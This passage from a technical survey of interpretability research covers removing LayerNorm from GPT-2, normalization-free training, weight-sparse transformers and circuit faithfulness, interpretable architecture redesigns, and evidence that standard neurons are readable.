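where $W_U$ is the unembedding. Subtracting *c* also changes σ, and the attribution leaves this out. Take again a two-entry stream in which one component writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 4), followed by RMSNorm. According to the attribution, the second component has no effect on the first entry. Removing it actually raises that entry from 0.85 to 1.41, so its direct effect is −0.57.

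When the divisor is constant, the attribution and the direct effect are the same expression, so the error is always zero. In GPT-2 Small with LayerNorm kept, further training raised the error from 49% to 58%, so attributions in standard models can be badly wrong.

The exact result still covers only a component's direct path to the output. Many components matter mainly through their effect on later layers, and tracing those indirect paths means going through softmax attention and GELU.

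### Attribution patching does not improve

*Activation patching* measures a component's whole effect, including the part that passes through later layers. The analyst runs the model on two prompts, copies one internal activation from the first run into the second, and records how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every activation tested. *Attribution patching* approximates the results for all activations at once by multiplying the difference in each activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation.

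This approximation assumes that the output changes in proportion to the activation. Researchers had suspected that LayerNorm caused much of the error, especially for the residual stream, where the approximation works particularly badly. LayerNorm cancels any change in the length of the residual stream vector, so the gradient in that direction is zero.

Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small must identify which of two people receives something. The errors were about as large without LayerNorm as with it. Averaged over layers, they were very slightly larger without it, but the difference was well within the variation between layers. Baroni and colleagues conclude that other nonlinearities probably cause most of the error. An analyst who relies on gradients would therefore gain little from removing LayerNorm alone, at least on this task.

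### Attention sinks and confidence neurons

Removing LayerNorm also changed how the models process the first token. In standard language models, many heads put much of their attention on this token, called an *attention sink*, and its vector grows very long. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector's length rises from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer, while in the version without LayerNorm it stays between about 300 and 500. The vector stayed short even in experiments without the extra loss term. LayerNorm had scaled the long vector down at the input to each layer, but the constant divisor that replaced it doesn't adjust to a vector's length.

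Attention sinks mostly survived the removal of LayerNorm. The share of heads that gave at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell from 55% in the original GPT-2 Medium to 45%. The first token's long vector is therefore not the only cause of attention sinks. The main improvement for an analyst is that this vector can now be compared with others without special treatment.

*Confidence neurons*, which are neurons in the last MLP layer that write strongly to the residual stream but affect all logits almost equally, stopped working when LayerNorm was removed. In a standard model, such a neuron increases the residual stream's norm, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger σ and the differences between logits shrink. This makes the model less confident without changing its ranking of the tokens. Without LayerNorm, the divisor is constant, so the neuron cannot have this effect. Baroni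 and colleagues found the same three confidence neurons in each version of GPT-2 Medium. Replacing their activations with averages raised the loss of the original model but not of the models without LayerNorm.

The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first calibration figure as 0.0019, but its confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020.) These comparisons are with the original model, so further training may account for part of the change. Further training also weakened the confidence neurons in the model that kept LayerNorm. Another possible cause is the pressure toward larger logits that Kanavalau and colleagues describe.

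A model without LayerNorm is thus a poor guide to how the original controls its confidence. It may be a better guide to other behavior, since the further training is brief, but nobody has compared the circuits of the two models in detail. Heimersheim proposes studying such models in place of GPT-2 Small as examples of capable language models that are easier to analyze, a purpose that doesn't require them to match the original.

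### "Small transformers" and newer models

Baroni and colleagues narrowed their claims over time. In July 2025, they wrote that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". By September, they said only that it was not essential for comparable performance. In the version presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, they limited this claim to "these models" and retitled the paper *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

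Baroni, Khara and colleagues give no reason for the new title, but it fits the evidence better. The largest model they tested, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion parameters and dates from 2019. Their conference slides list three open questions: whether removal works beyond GPT-2 XL, why the models are overconfident, and what makes the removal unstable.

Most current models use RMSNorm, for which the substitution is mathematically simpler because there is no mean to subtract. The closest published test is by Kanavalau and colleagues, who trained models with RMSNorm, SwiGLU and rotary position encoding from scratch on simple children's stories, gradually removing the normalization during training. With the final RMSNorm kept, the loss increased by 0.031 nats at 1 million parameters and 0.009 at 30 million. With all normalization removed, it increased by 0.039 and 0.010. These increases are larger than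 the variation between the six random seeds at each size, so they are probably real. The researchers excluded from the average one 9-million-parameter run without any normalization, which ended with an unusually high loss.

The 30-million-parameter model that kept its final RMSNorm also generated text 15–18% faster than the standard one. The speedup would probably be smaller in a larger model, where matrix multiplications take up more of the running time.

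It is hard to predict from these small models whether a modern one with billions of parameters could be converted. Kanavalau and colleagues warn that they did not test the very large activations that occur in modern models. A constant divisor would pass these on at full size. Some architectures may also rely on normalization more than GPT-2 does, such as *looped transformers*, which apply the same block many times. In *LayerNorm as Implicit Gain Control in Looped Transformers*, Buehlmaier (2026) argues that LayerNorm helps keep the loop stable by making the block less sensitive when activations are large. A constant divisor would not have this effect.

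### Training with Dynamic Tanh

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced each normalization layer before training with a function they call Dynamic Tanh:

$$\text{DyT}(x)=\gamma\odot\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$$

Dynamic Tanh replaces the normalization step in LayerNorm with tanh(αx), applied to each entry x of the vector separately. α is a learned number shared by all entries and tokens in a layer. The idea came from plotting the inputs and outputs of LayerNorm in trained image and speech models. For any one token, the points lie on a straight line, but tokens with larger values have flatter lines. Together, the lines form an S-shaped curve much like tanh.

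For small inputs, tanh(α*x*) is almost equal to α*x*, so Dynamic Tanh acts like FakeLN without the mean subtraction, with α in place of 1/σ̄. In trained models, α ends up close to 1/σ. Unlike FakeLN, Dynamic Tanh limits extreme values.

The researchers trained LLaMA models of four sizes on 200 billion tokens with RMSNorm or Dynamic Tanh:

| Model size | Training loss, RMSNorm | Training loss, Dynamic Tanh | Initial α (attention / elsewhere) |
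|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.59 | 1.60 | 0.8 / 0.2 |
| 13 billion | 1.53 | 1.54 | 0.6 / 0.15 |
| 34 billion | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.2 / 0.05 |
| 70 billion | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.2 / 0.05 |

Average accuracy on 15 tasks was the same to three digits at every size. These models are far larger than any from which researchers have removed LayerNorm by further training. But the losses are rounded, so two losses reported as 1.45 could differ by almost 0.01 nats, equivalent to about a quarter of the model's size at 50 billion parameters. Dynamic Tanh also had some tuning advantages, since the researchers chose its initial α for each size by comparing training runs of 30 billion tokens and added a learned scale after the embedding. Wider models needed a smaller α, while depth hardly mattered. Dynamic Tanh cut the time per training step by 8% in the 7-billion-parameter model.

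Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, searched for a better function and settled on Derf, which replaces tanh(α*x*) with erf(α*x* + *s*). The error function erf is a rescaled version of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and *s* is a learned shift. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on OpenWebText:

| Function | Validation loss | Training loss |
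|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 2.94 | 2.948 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 2.97 | 2.982 |
| Derf | 2.94 | 2.970 |

Derf matched LayerNorm on unseen text despite a higher training loss. Chen and colleagues attribute this to better generalization, because a function that does not adapt to each token has less freedom to overfit. The 0.03-nat gap for Dynamic Tanh is larger than its gap in the LLaMA models, even though the researchers tuned the initial α here too. The published comparison of Derf with LayerNorm in language models covers only this small model size.

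### Why squashing removes the coupling but not the nonlinearity

LayerNorm couples all the entries of the stream by dividing them by a shared number. An elementwise function such as Dynamic Tanh acts on each entry separately, so in the example with (3, 0) and (0, 4), removing the second component would leave the first entry of the output unchanged.

*On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) connects the two kinds of function by a similar decoupling. The idea is easiest to see with RMSNorm. With γ = 1, RMSNorm turns entry $x_i$ into

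$$\frac{\sqrt n\,x_i}{\sqrt{x_i^2+\sum_{j\neq i}x_j^2}}$$

If a constant *C* replaces the sum over the other entries, each output depends only on its own input:

$$\frac{\sqrt n\,x_i}{\sqrt{x_i^2+C}}$$

This is an S-shaped curve, nearly straight around zero and flat for extreme inputs. The paper calls this kind of function a dynamic inverse square root unit and finds that it is closer than tanh to normalization in how it handles outliers.

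The remaining dependence on $x_i$ is nonlinear, so the effects of separate contributions to the same entry do not simply add. If two components each write 1 to an entry and α is 1, the tanh of their sum is 0.96, while the tanh of each is 0.76, which would total 1.52. In a real model, nearly every component writes to nearly every entry, so the components still affect one another through the tanh.

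Dynamic Tanh may be harder to analyze than LayerNorm. Once σ is known for a token, LayerNorm is linear, so one number per layer describes what it did. With Dynamic Tanh, the analyst needs a separate slope for every entry, or 4,096 per layer in the 7-billion-parameter model. Freezing the slopes, as analysts now freeze σ, would again be only an approximation. Baroni and colleagues object to using Dynamic Tanh for interpretability because it leaves a nonlinear function whose role nobody understands.

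Leaving out the tanh does not work when training from scratch. In image models, Zhu and colleagues found that training with α*x* alone soon broke down. Chen and colleagues found the same. Of the unbounded functions they tried, the fastest-growing one that still allowed training was logarithmic. This is why a fully linear replacement has so far required training with normalization and removing it later.

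Two results from image models suggest that analysts could try replacing LayerNorm in language models with a function that is exactly linear between −1 and 1 and constant outside that range. In Chen and colleagues' tests, an image model with this function reached 82.3% accuracy, the same as with LayerNorm. As with ReLU, an analyst who knows which entries fall outside the linear range could treat the function as exactly linear for the rest. Zhu and colleagues plotted the LayerNorm layers of an image model and found that about 99% of the values lay in the nearly linear part of the curve.

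The other alternative is σReparam, which controls the size of the weight matrices during training and leaves no extra function in the finished model. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, it came within 0.2 percentage points of LayerNorm on image classification at both model sizes. Older methods that rely only on carefully chosen initial weights were 5 to 8 points worse.

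## Whole-model redesigns, from sparse weights to separate streams

A model with ReLU, entmax attention or no LayerNorm still has dense weight matrices, so each neuron reads from and writes to every entry of the residual stream. Some researchers have redesigned the whole model to limit these connections. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers go furthest. Their circuits for simple tasks are about 16 times smaller than those of a standard model with the same loss, but the models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. There is also evidence that some of the pruned circuits are unfaithful. Milder redesigns, which split the residual stream or replace attention with a few shared channels, raised the loss by 0.06 to 0.20 nats in small models.

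### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models much like GPT-2 in which most weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is not. Training works as follows:

1. Update all the weights with an ordinary optimizer step.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the entries with the largest magnitudes and set the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.
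3. Repeat, lowering the fraction from 100% to the target over the first half of training (the first 80% for the largest, sparsest models).

The optimizer still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so a connection can return if its update is large enough. The limit also applies to the embeddings and biases. A milder limit on activations sets three quarters of them to zero at each point where a layer reads, computes or writes.

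The models keep GELU, softmax attention and RMSNorm, so those components still create the same obstacles to analysis. The analyst gains a short list of connections for each neuron. The one dense part is a table of which token tends to follow which. This table is easy to read, and with it the sparse weights don't need to store the same information.

Most of the models have 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 entries. Their training data was Python code generated by two GPT-4 models, part of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

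### Pruning the model to a circuit

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. They define a *node* as a single neuron, a single attention channel (one entry of a query, key or value), or one place where a layer reads from or writes to an entry of the residual stream. An *edge* is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

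For each task, a pruning algorithm learns which nodes to keep by minimizing the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept. It replaces the activation of each node it removes with that node's average over the training data. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the correct continuation. The results depend heavily on the algorithm's settings, so the team tried 256 combinations for each model and task.

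### The string-closing circuit

In Python, a string that opens with a single quote must close with one, and likewise for double quotes. The sparse model's circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read the token that opens the string. One responds to either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output as its key. The query at the final token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote and ignores the tokens in between.
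3. The head uses the second neuron's output as its value, and so copies the type of quote to the final token.
4. A positive value there raises the probability of a closing double quote, and a negative value that of a single quote.

The two neurons and the attention channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. This makes Gao and colleagues optimistic that an analyst could have found the circuit without knowing the task.

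Other circuits were harder to analyze. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, a model averages an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. The main channels of this circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, too many to trace easily without examples of the task. But this explanation implies that the average should fall below the threshold in a very long nested list, and the full, unpruned model did close such a list with one bracket too few. Very long nested lists caused the same mistake in standard models of similar capability.

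The team chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. They could only partly explain the third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string.

### Smaller circuits at a much higher price

To compare circuit sizes fairly, Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse model and a standard model that had similar losses on ordinary code. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had, on average across the tasks, about one sixteenth as many edges.

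Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of weights fixed shrinks the circuits but raises the loss. Making it wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed shrinks the circuits and lowers the loss. A wider model can arrange the same number of connections in more ways, and each neuron has fewer of them. Training on more text lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger.

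The team could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this as an open challenge.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as standard models of similar capability, in both training and use. For a standard model with 1.5 billion parameters and 30 billion training tokens, reducing both tenfold cuts compute by a factor of 100, the low end of that range, and raises loss by about 0.8 nats, according to Besiroglu and colleagues' constants.

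Part of the inefficiency comes from the hardware. GPUs do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply dense blocks of numbers. On NVIDIA's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Nonzero weights scattered through a matrix do not form dense blocks, so a program that skips the zeros has to use the slower units. Skipping them was worthwhile only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. Computing the gradients also involves multiplying dense matrices, however sparse the weights are.

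Better code and training methods could narrow the gap, for example by preventing some of the many neuron deaths that occur during training. But Gao and colleagues argue that matrix multiplication with scattered weights can never be as efficient on any chip as with dense weights, and they do not expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

### Connecting a sparse model to a dense one

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes getting around the inefficiency by training interpretable models more efficiently or by extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at extraction. They trained a four-layer sparse model alongside a frozen four-layer dense one, with a *bridge* before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's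 and a decoder that translates back.

Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, for matching the dense model's predictions. Each hybrid switches models only once, so training does not test every mixture of layers.

The researchers then used the sparse model to edit the dense one. They changed a node that tracks quote type from "double" to "single" and sent the change through the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second edit, to a node that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The two models evidently share some structure, but two hand-picked nodes are not enough to show that a sparse circuit explains how the dense model performs the task.

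A newer method converts the dense weights directly. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix by the product of two sparse ones:

$$W\approx AB$$

Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a unit that reads from a few entries and writes to a few others. The method fits *A* and *B* to reproduce the layer's outputs on sample text.

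Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small this way. The small errors added up to a loss of 3.90, which further training of the nonzero entries reduced to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with about as many nonzero weights reached 3.45, but it used 2.9 billion tokens, while the conversion used 21 million. Both models are sparse, so comparing them does not show how much capability was lost relative to GPT-2 itself. They are also much less sparse than OpenAI's, with about a third of the weights remaining.

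### Evidence that pruned circuits can be unfaithful

Gao and colleagues found that their circuits perform the task alone, and that removing them from the full model severely damages performance. They acknowledge that a stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant activation with values it takes on other text, not just with its average, and that their circuits do not fully pass such tests.

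In 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship program repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker and less consistent advantage on the third. But four further tests suggested that the pruned circuits can differ from what the full model computes:

- **A nonsense task.** The researcher asked for the word "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman, where the model would normally predict "he" or "she". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10.
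- **Missing attention.** In the full model, one head attends strongly to the person's name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token and still finds the gender, because the remaining value channels respond only to names.
- **Changed roles.** One node responds to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one.
- **Different generalization.** The model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people. During pruning, the two always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. Many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong.

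Normalization is part of the problem. Pruning shortens the residual stream vector, so the last normalization layer divides by a smaller number and amplifies the few contributions that remain. When the researcher held the divisors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. The change improved generalization in the larger of two models but worsened it in the smaller one.

In an important departure from the original, the replication set removed activations to zero instead of their averages, because this gave smaller circuits. The researcher later suspected that using averages would have been more faithful, though it required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The results concern only the pruning algorithm and leave open whether sparse training makes models easier to understand. Another researcher, who works on splitting weights into simpler components, reported similar problems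 and suggested addressing them by removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the unused nodes, so that a circuit cannot rely on their errors canceling out.

OpenAI's bracket circuit is less open to this criticism because it predicted a mistake that the full model then made. The criticism applies more to the 16-fold figure, which depends on the pruning algorithm for all 20 tasks. Checking that figure would require repeating the comparison with a stricter test of faithfulness.

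Other studies also found that results depend on how researchers extract circuits. In Yan and colleagues' comparison, removing the sparsely trained model's circuits barely changed performance on two of four tasks, or even improved it. However, they ranked nodes by a quick estimate of importance. In Gao and colleagues' tests, that method found much larger circuits than learned pruning did.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse models of about 416 million parameters to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. They then compared the circuits used by a dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero. The overlap was low, sometimes close to chance, when they compared groups of connections. It was much higher when they compared the ten highest-scoring attention heads, but only because a fixed rule broke ties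 between heads with equal scores. Most of this agreement disappeared when they broke ties at random.

### Describing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set a single weight to zero, leave the rest of the model intact instead of pruning it, and record where the predictions change. A language model then uses the most affected passages to write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

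To test the rule, the researchers keep the weight only where the rule applies and remove it everywhere else. If the rule is right, this should restore most of the lost performance, while keeping the weight only where the rule does not apply should restore very little. A weight passes if the rule accounts for at least 75% of its effect by both measures and applies to no more than half of all tokens. The robust rate counts only weights that reliably pass on ten new samples of text.

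| Model | Passes on the original text | Passes on one new sample | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model (simple stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model (simple stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense (general text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover a sample of the nonzero weights in the MLP layers. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. The sparse one's robust rate is more than six times the other's, though the two were not matched for loss.

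Among the weights that affect the loss most, about a quarter pass in the sparse models. One neuron in OpenAI's model fires on numbers, and its nine input weights have separate roles, such as detecting one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers.

This is good evidence that sparse training itself changes the weights, since the evidence does not depend on finding a circuit. But most nonzero weights fail the test, and a rule for when a weight matters does not explain what the weight computes. The rules are mostly lists of tokens and cannot easily express meaning or longer context, so the method may miss weights that a person could explain. Changing the language model that writes the rules shifted the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

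### The Dual-Stream Transformer

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, keep the weights mostly dense but restrict where each layer can write. They split the residual stream into two parts:

$$x=x_t+x_e$$

Attention layers write only to the token stream $x_t$, which starts as the token's embedding. MLP layers write only to the context stream $x_e$, which starts at zero. Queries, keys and MLP layers read the sum of the two streams, but values come only from the token stream. An analyst can therefore distinguish what attention layers wrote from what MLP layers wrote.

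The design also limits how attention heads mix. With *independent* mixing, each head has its own section of the stream, and its value and output matrices cannot pass information to the other heads' sections. With *Kronecker* mixing, heads exchange information, but a single number controls the flow from one head to another. Six heads therefore use a table of 36 numbers instead of a matrix with about 266,000.

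Kerce and Fox trained models with about 29 million parameters on school materials:

| Mixing between heads | Loss | Increase (nats) | Increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.42 | – | – |
| Kronecker in attention, dense in the MLP | 2.48 | 0.06 | 2.5% |
| Independent in attention, dense in the MLP | 2.50 | 0.08 | 3.3% |
| Independent in both | 2.62 | 0.20 | 7.9% |

These increases do not include the effect of splitting the model into two streams, because the dense baseline already has two. In a separate experiment with Kronecker mixing, the loss was 2.58 with one stream and 2.67 with two, an increase of 0.09 nats. The two experiments used different vocabularies and amounts of training, so their increases cannot simply be added, but the total increase is probably well above 2.5%. However, restricted mixing removes parameters, and a comparison at equal compute might narrow the gaps.

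The evidence for easier interpretation is weak. In the model with independent attention, one head attended to the noun that a pronoun refers to in 48% of cases, while in the dense model several heads did so in 25–30%. Kerce and Fox also multiplied the attention scores by up to 16, which makes each head attend almost entirely to one token. The loss rose by 16% with Kronecker mixing and by 20% in the dense model. They take the modest increase as a sign that the models learned discrete algorithms, but because the dense model's increase was similar, the test provides little evidence about the redesign.

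### The Prototype Transformer

Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, replace attention with 32 shared channels per layer and keep SwiGLU and RMSNorm. A learned vector, the *prototype*, controls each channel. The more a token's vector resembles a prototype, the more of its information goes into that channel. Channel *k* then holds a weighted average of the earlier tokens:

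$$m_k(i)=\frac{\sum_{j<i}\beta_k^{\,i-j}\,w_k(x_j)\,Vx_j}{\sum_{j<i}\beta_k^{\,i-j}\,w_k(x_j)}$$

Here $w_k(x_j)$ is the share of token *j* that goes to channel *k*, and $\beta_k$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly earlier tokens fade from the channel. The current token reads from each channel in proportion to its similarity to that channel's prototype. Each channel averages its inputs, so unrelated information would blur together, which encourages channels to specialize. Some prototypes came to represent nameable concepts, such as "woman", and the researchers could edit the model's behavior through them with little effect on its other predictions.

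At the largest size tested, with 12 layers and a residual stream of 512 entries, the Prototype Transformer had a perplexity of 29.5, compared with 25.8 for a LLaMA-style transformer and 26.5 for Mamba, a recurrent design. Its loss was 0.13 nats higher than the transformer's. It also made poor use of long texts. In smaller models, doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens raised its perplexity from 80.7 to 83.0, while the transformer's fell slightly.

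When a language model judged samples of generated text, the Prototype Transformer earned an Elo rating of 1021 and the transformer 975, which corresponds to the Prototype Transformer winning about 57% of comparisons. With models this small, one automated judge's preference does not outweigh the gap in perplexity.

### Steerling-8B

In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released a much larger redesign, with 8.4 billion parameters. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) states that the model can trace each token it generates to the prompt, to human-readable concepts and to its training data. The model's computation passes through a layer of labeled concepts, which a user can turn up or down.

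*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that its model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, each trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute. By Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, 2 to 16 times as much text would by itself lower the loss by about 0.02 to 0.05 nats. The model also generates text by a form of diffusion, unlike many of its competitors. The gap in scores therefore does not measure the capability cost of the concept layer, which would require a comparison with a model trained in the same way without that layer. Guide Labs reports that both capability and interpretability improved with scale in models spanning three orders of magnitude of compute.

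One objection to *Steerling-8B*, raised in a forum post, is that training the concept layer to match human labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts do not cause its outputs. Turning concepts up and down is one way to check. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) did this on medical cases, as part of a wider test of interpretability methods, and concluded that these methods could not correct language models' errors.

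### Comparison with single-component swaps

Most of these redesigns cost more than replacing one component, and researchers have tested them on smaller models:

| Change | Largest models compared | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Squared ReLU in place of SwiGLU | 30 billion parameters | About 1% of the loss |
| Entmax in place of softmax | 1 billion | No clear drop on nine tasks |
| Removing LayerNorm | 1.5 billion | 0.01–0.07 nats |
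| Bilinear MLP and attention layers | 500 million | About 4% more data |
| Separate streams, Kronecker mixing | 29 million | 0.06 nats, plus the cost of the split |
| Separate streams, independent mixing | 29 million | 0.20 nats, plus the cost of the split |
| Prototypes in place of attention | 12 layers, width 512 | 0.13 nats |
| Sparse weights | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100–1,000 times the compute |

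A loss gap of 0.06 nats makes a 29-million-parameter model perform like a standard model 14% smaller, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model perform like one 41% smaller, according to Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling-law constants. The Dual-Stream Transformer would be competitive at 1.5 billion parameters only if its gap shrank considerably, and nobody has trained one large enough to test whether it does.

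Sparse weights require far more compute than any of the other changes, but they have the largest measured effect on circuits. Draye and colleagues' removal of attention connections comes closest, leaving circuits with 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads on most tasks. Those circuits still contain whole heads and dense MLP layers, whereas every weight in the string-closing circuit has been identified.

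## How much of an unmodified model can already be read

A substitution is useful only to the extent that it lets analysts learn more than they could from a standard model. In 2026, several studies found that standard neurons are much easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed. If this is right, there is little reason to make substitutions designed to produce cleaner neurons, though substitutions that simplify the steps between neurons, such as removing LayerNorm, would still be useful.

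Earlier results were discouraging. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire cites two in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). In 2023, Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. That year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Such figures depend heavily on how "interpretable" is defined, since raters in the softmax linear unit study had judged about 35% of standard neurons interpretable.

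### Circuits of about 200 neurons

A neuron can be a useful unit of analysis even if nobody has put its meaning into words. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They scored each neuron by its contribution to the model's preference for the right verb form and kept the highest-scoring ones. They then replaced the activation of every other neuron with its average. If *m* is the logit of the right form minus that of the wrong one, the circuit's faithfulness is

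$$\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{none})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{none})}$$

where *m*(none) is the value when averages replace all the neurons. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's whole preference. The researchers also did the reverse and replaced only the circuit's neurons, which should bring the same ratio down to 0. About 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests. The model has about 459,000 neurons, and the circuit counts a neuron separately at each token.

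To do equally well, a circuit needed about as many sparse autoencoder features as neurons. Earlier comparisons had favored autoencoders partly because researchers had used the MLP layer's output instead of the neurons themselves, which made circuits about 100 times larger, and partly because they had used a noisier scoring method. Arora and colleagues' method treats the model as linear for a given sentence by holding the normalization divisor, the sigmoid factor inside Swish, and the attention weights at their actual values. One backward pass then gives a score for every neuron.

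These approximations affect only the choice of neurons, because the final tests use the original model. The circuit is also less likely to be an artifact than the pruned circuits in weight-sparse models, since no algorithm adjusted it until it succeeded at the task. But each sentence followed one of four simple templates, and a list of MLP neurons doesn't explain why the attention heads attend where they do.

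Arora and colleagues also tried a two-step question, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of neurons that represent the intermediate step, the state, and changing those neurons changed the model's answer.

### Counting a neuron's jobs

In a SwiGLU layer, a neuron's output can be positive or negative. Cammarata treats each sign as a separate *pole* and estimates how many jobs each pole has. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata and colleagues did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Models with up to trillions of parameters gave similar results.

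Counting poles separately makes sense because the two signs push the residual stream in opposite directions, but it raises the figure, since a neuron with two unrelated functions, one for each sign, counts as two clean poles. The estimate also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the analyst ignores it. One neuron fires strongly on the Titanic and weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata regards the weaker activations as related to the neuron's main function, but a stricter rater might count several functions. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and the 90% as a rough guide.

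The essay also offers an explanation for neurons that look polysemantic, called *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron extends from what it already detects to something similar. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it detected unrelated things. Unlike features that share a neuron under superposition, which may be unrelated, these are connected by a history that an analyst can recover. Cammarata followed neurons through training instead of guessing their histories, which matters because a chain of small steps can connect almost any two concepts after the fact.

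*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, uses a more exact definition. The study examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each context in which a neuron fires, it traced which earlier neurons drive that neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar circuits into *modes*. Texts that look unrelated can share a mode if the neuron plays the same role in processing them. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

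Tigges and colleagues also measured how much the model depends on weak activations. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts to zero for each token, the loss rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, that would be an increase of 0.058 nats, about as much as TinyLlama's loss rose when it was converted to bilinear layers. The model being analyzed keeps its full capability because it still runs with all its neurons, but an explanation based only on the strong activations leaves out weak ones that together affect the loss about as much as several of the substitutions do.

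AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. With a description, a language model could distinguish text on which the neuron fires from random text 95% of the time. This test is fairly easy when a neuron has a narrow subject, because random text will seldom mention it. A harder test was to predict the neuron's activation on each token and use the predictions in place of the real values. For strong activations, the substitution repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most such a repair could achieve. Tigges and colleagues found that descriptions were most accurate for the strongest activations, and acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

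### Judging neurons by what they write

A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written for Anthropic's fellowship program, therefore examines what this vector represents as well as what makes the neuron fire. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron promotes "John" in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from a list of its inputs, but its output has one obvious meaning. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention "John".

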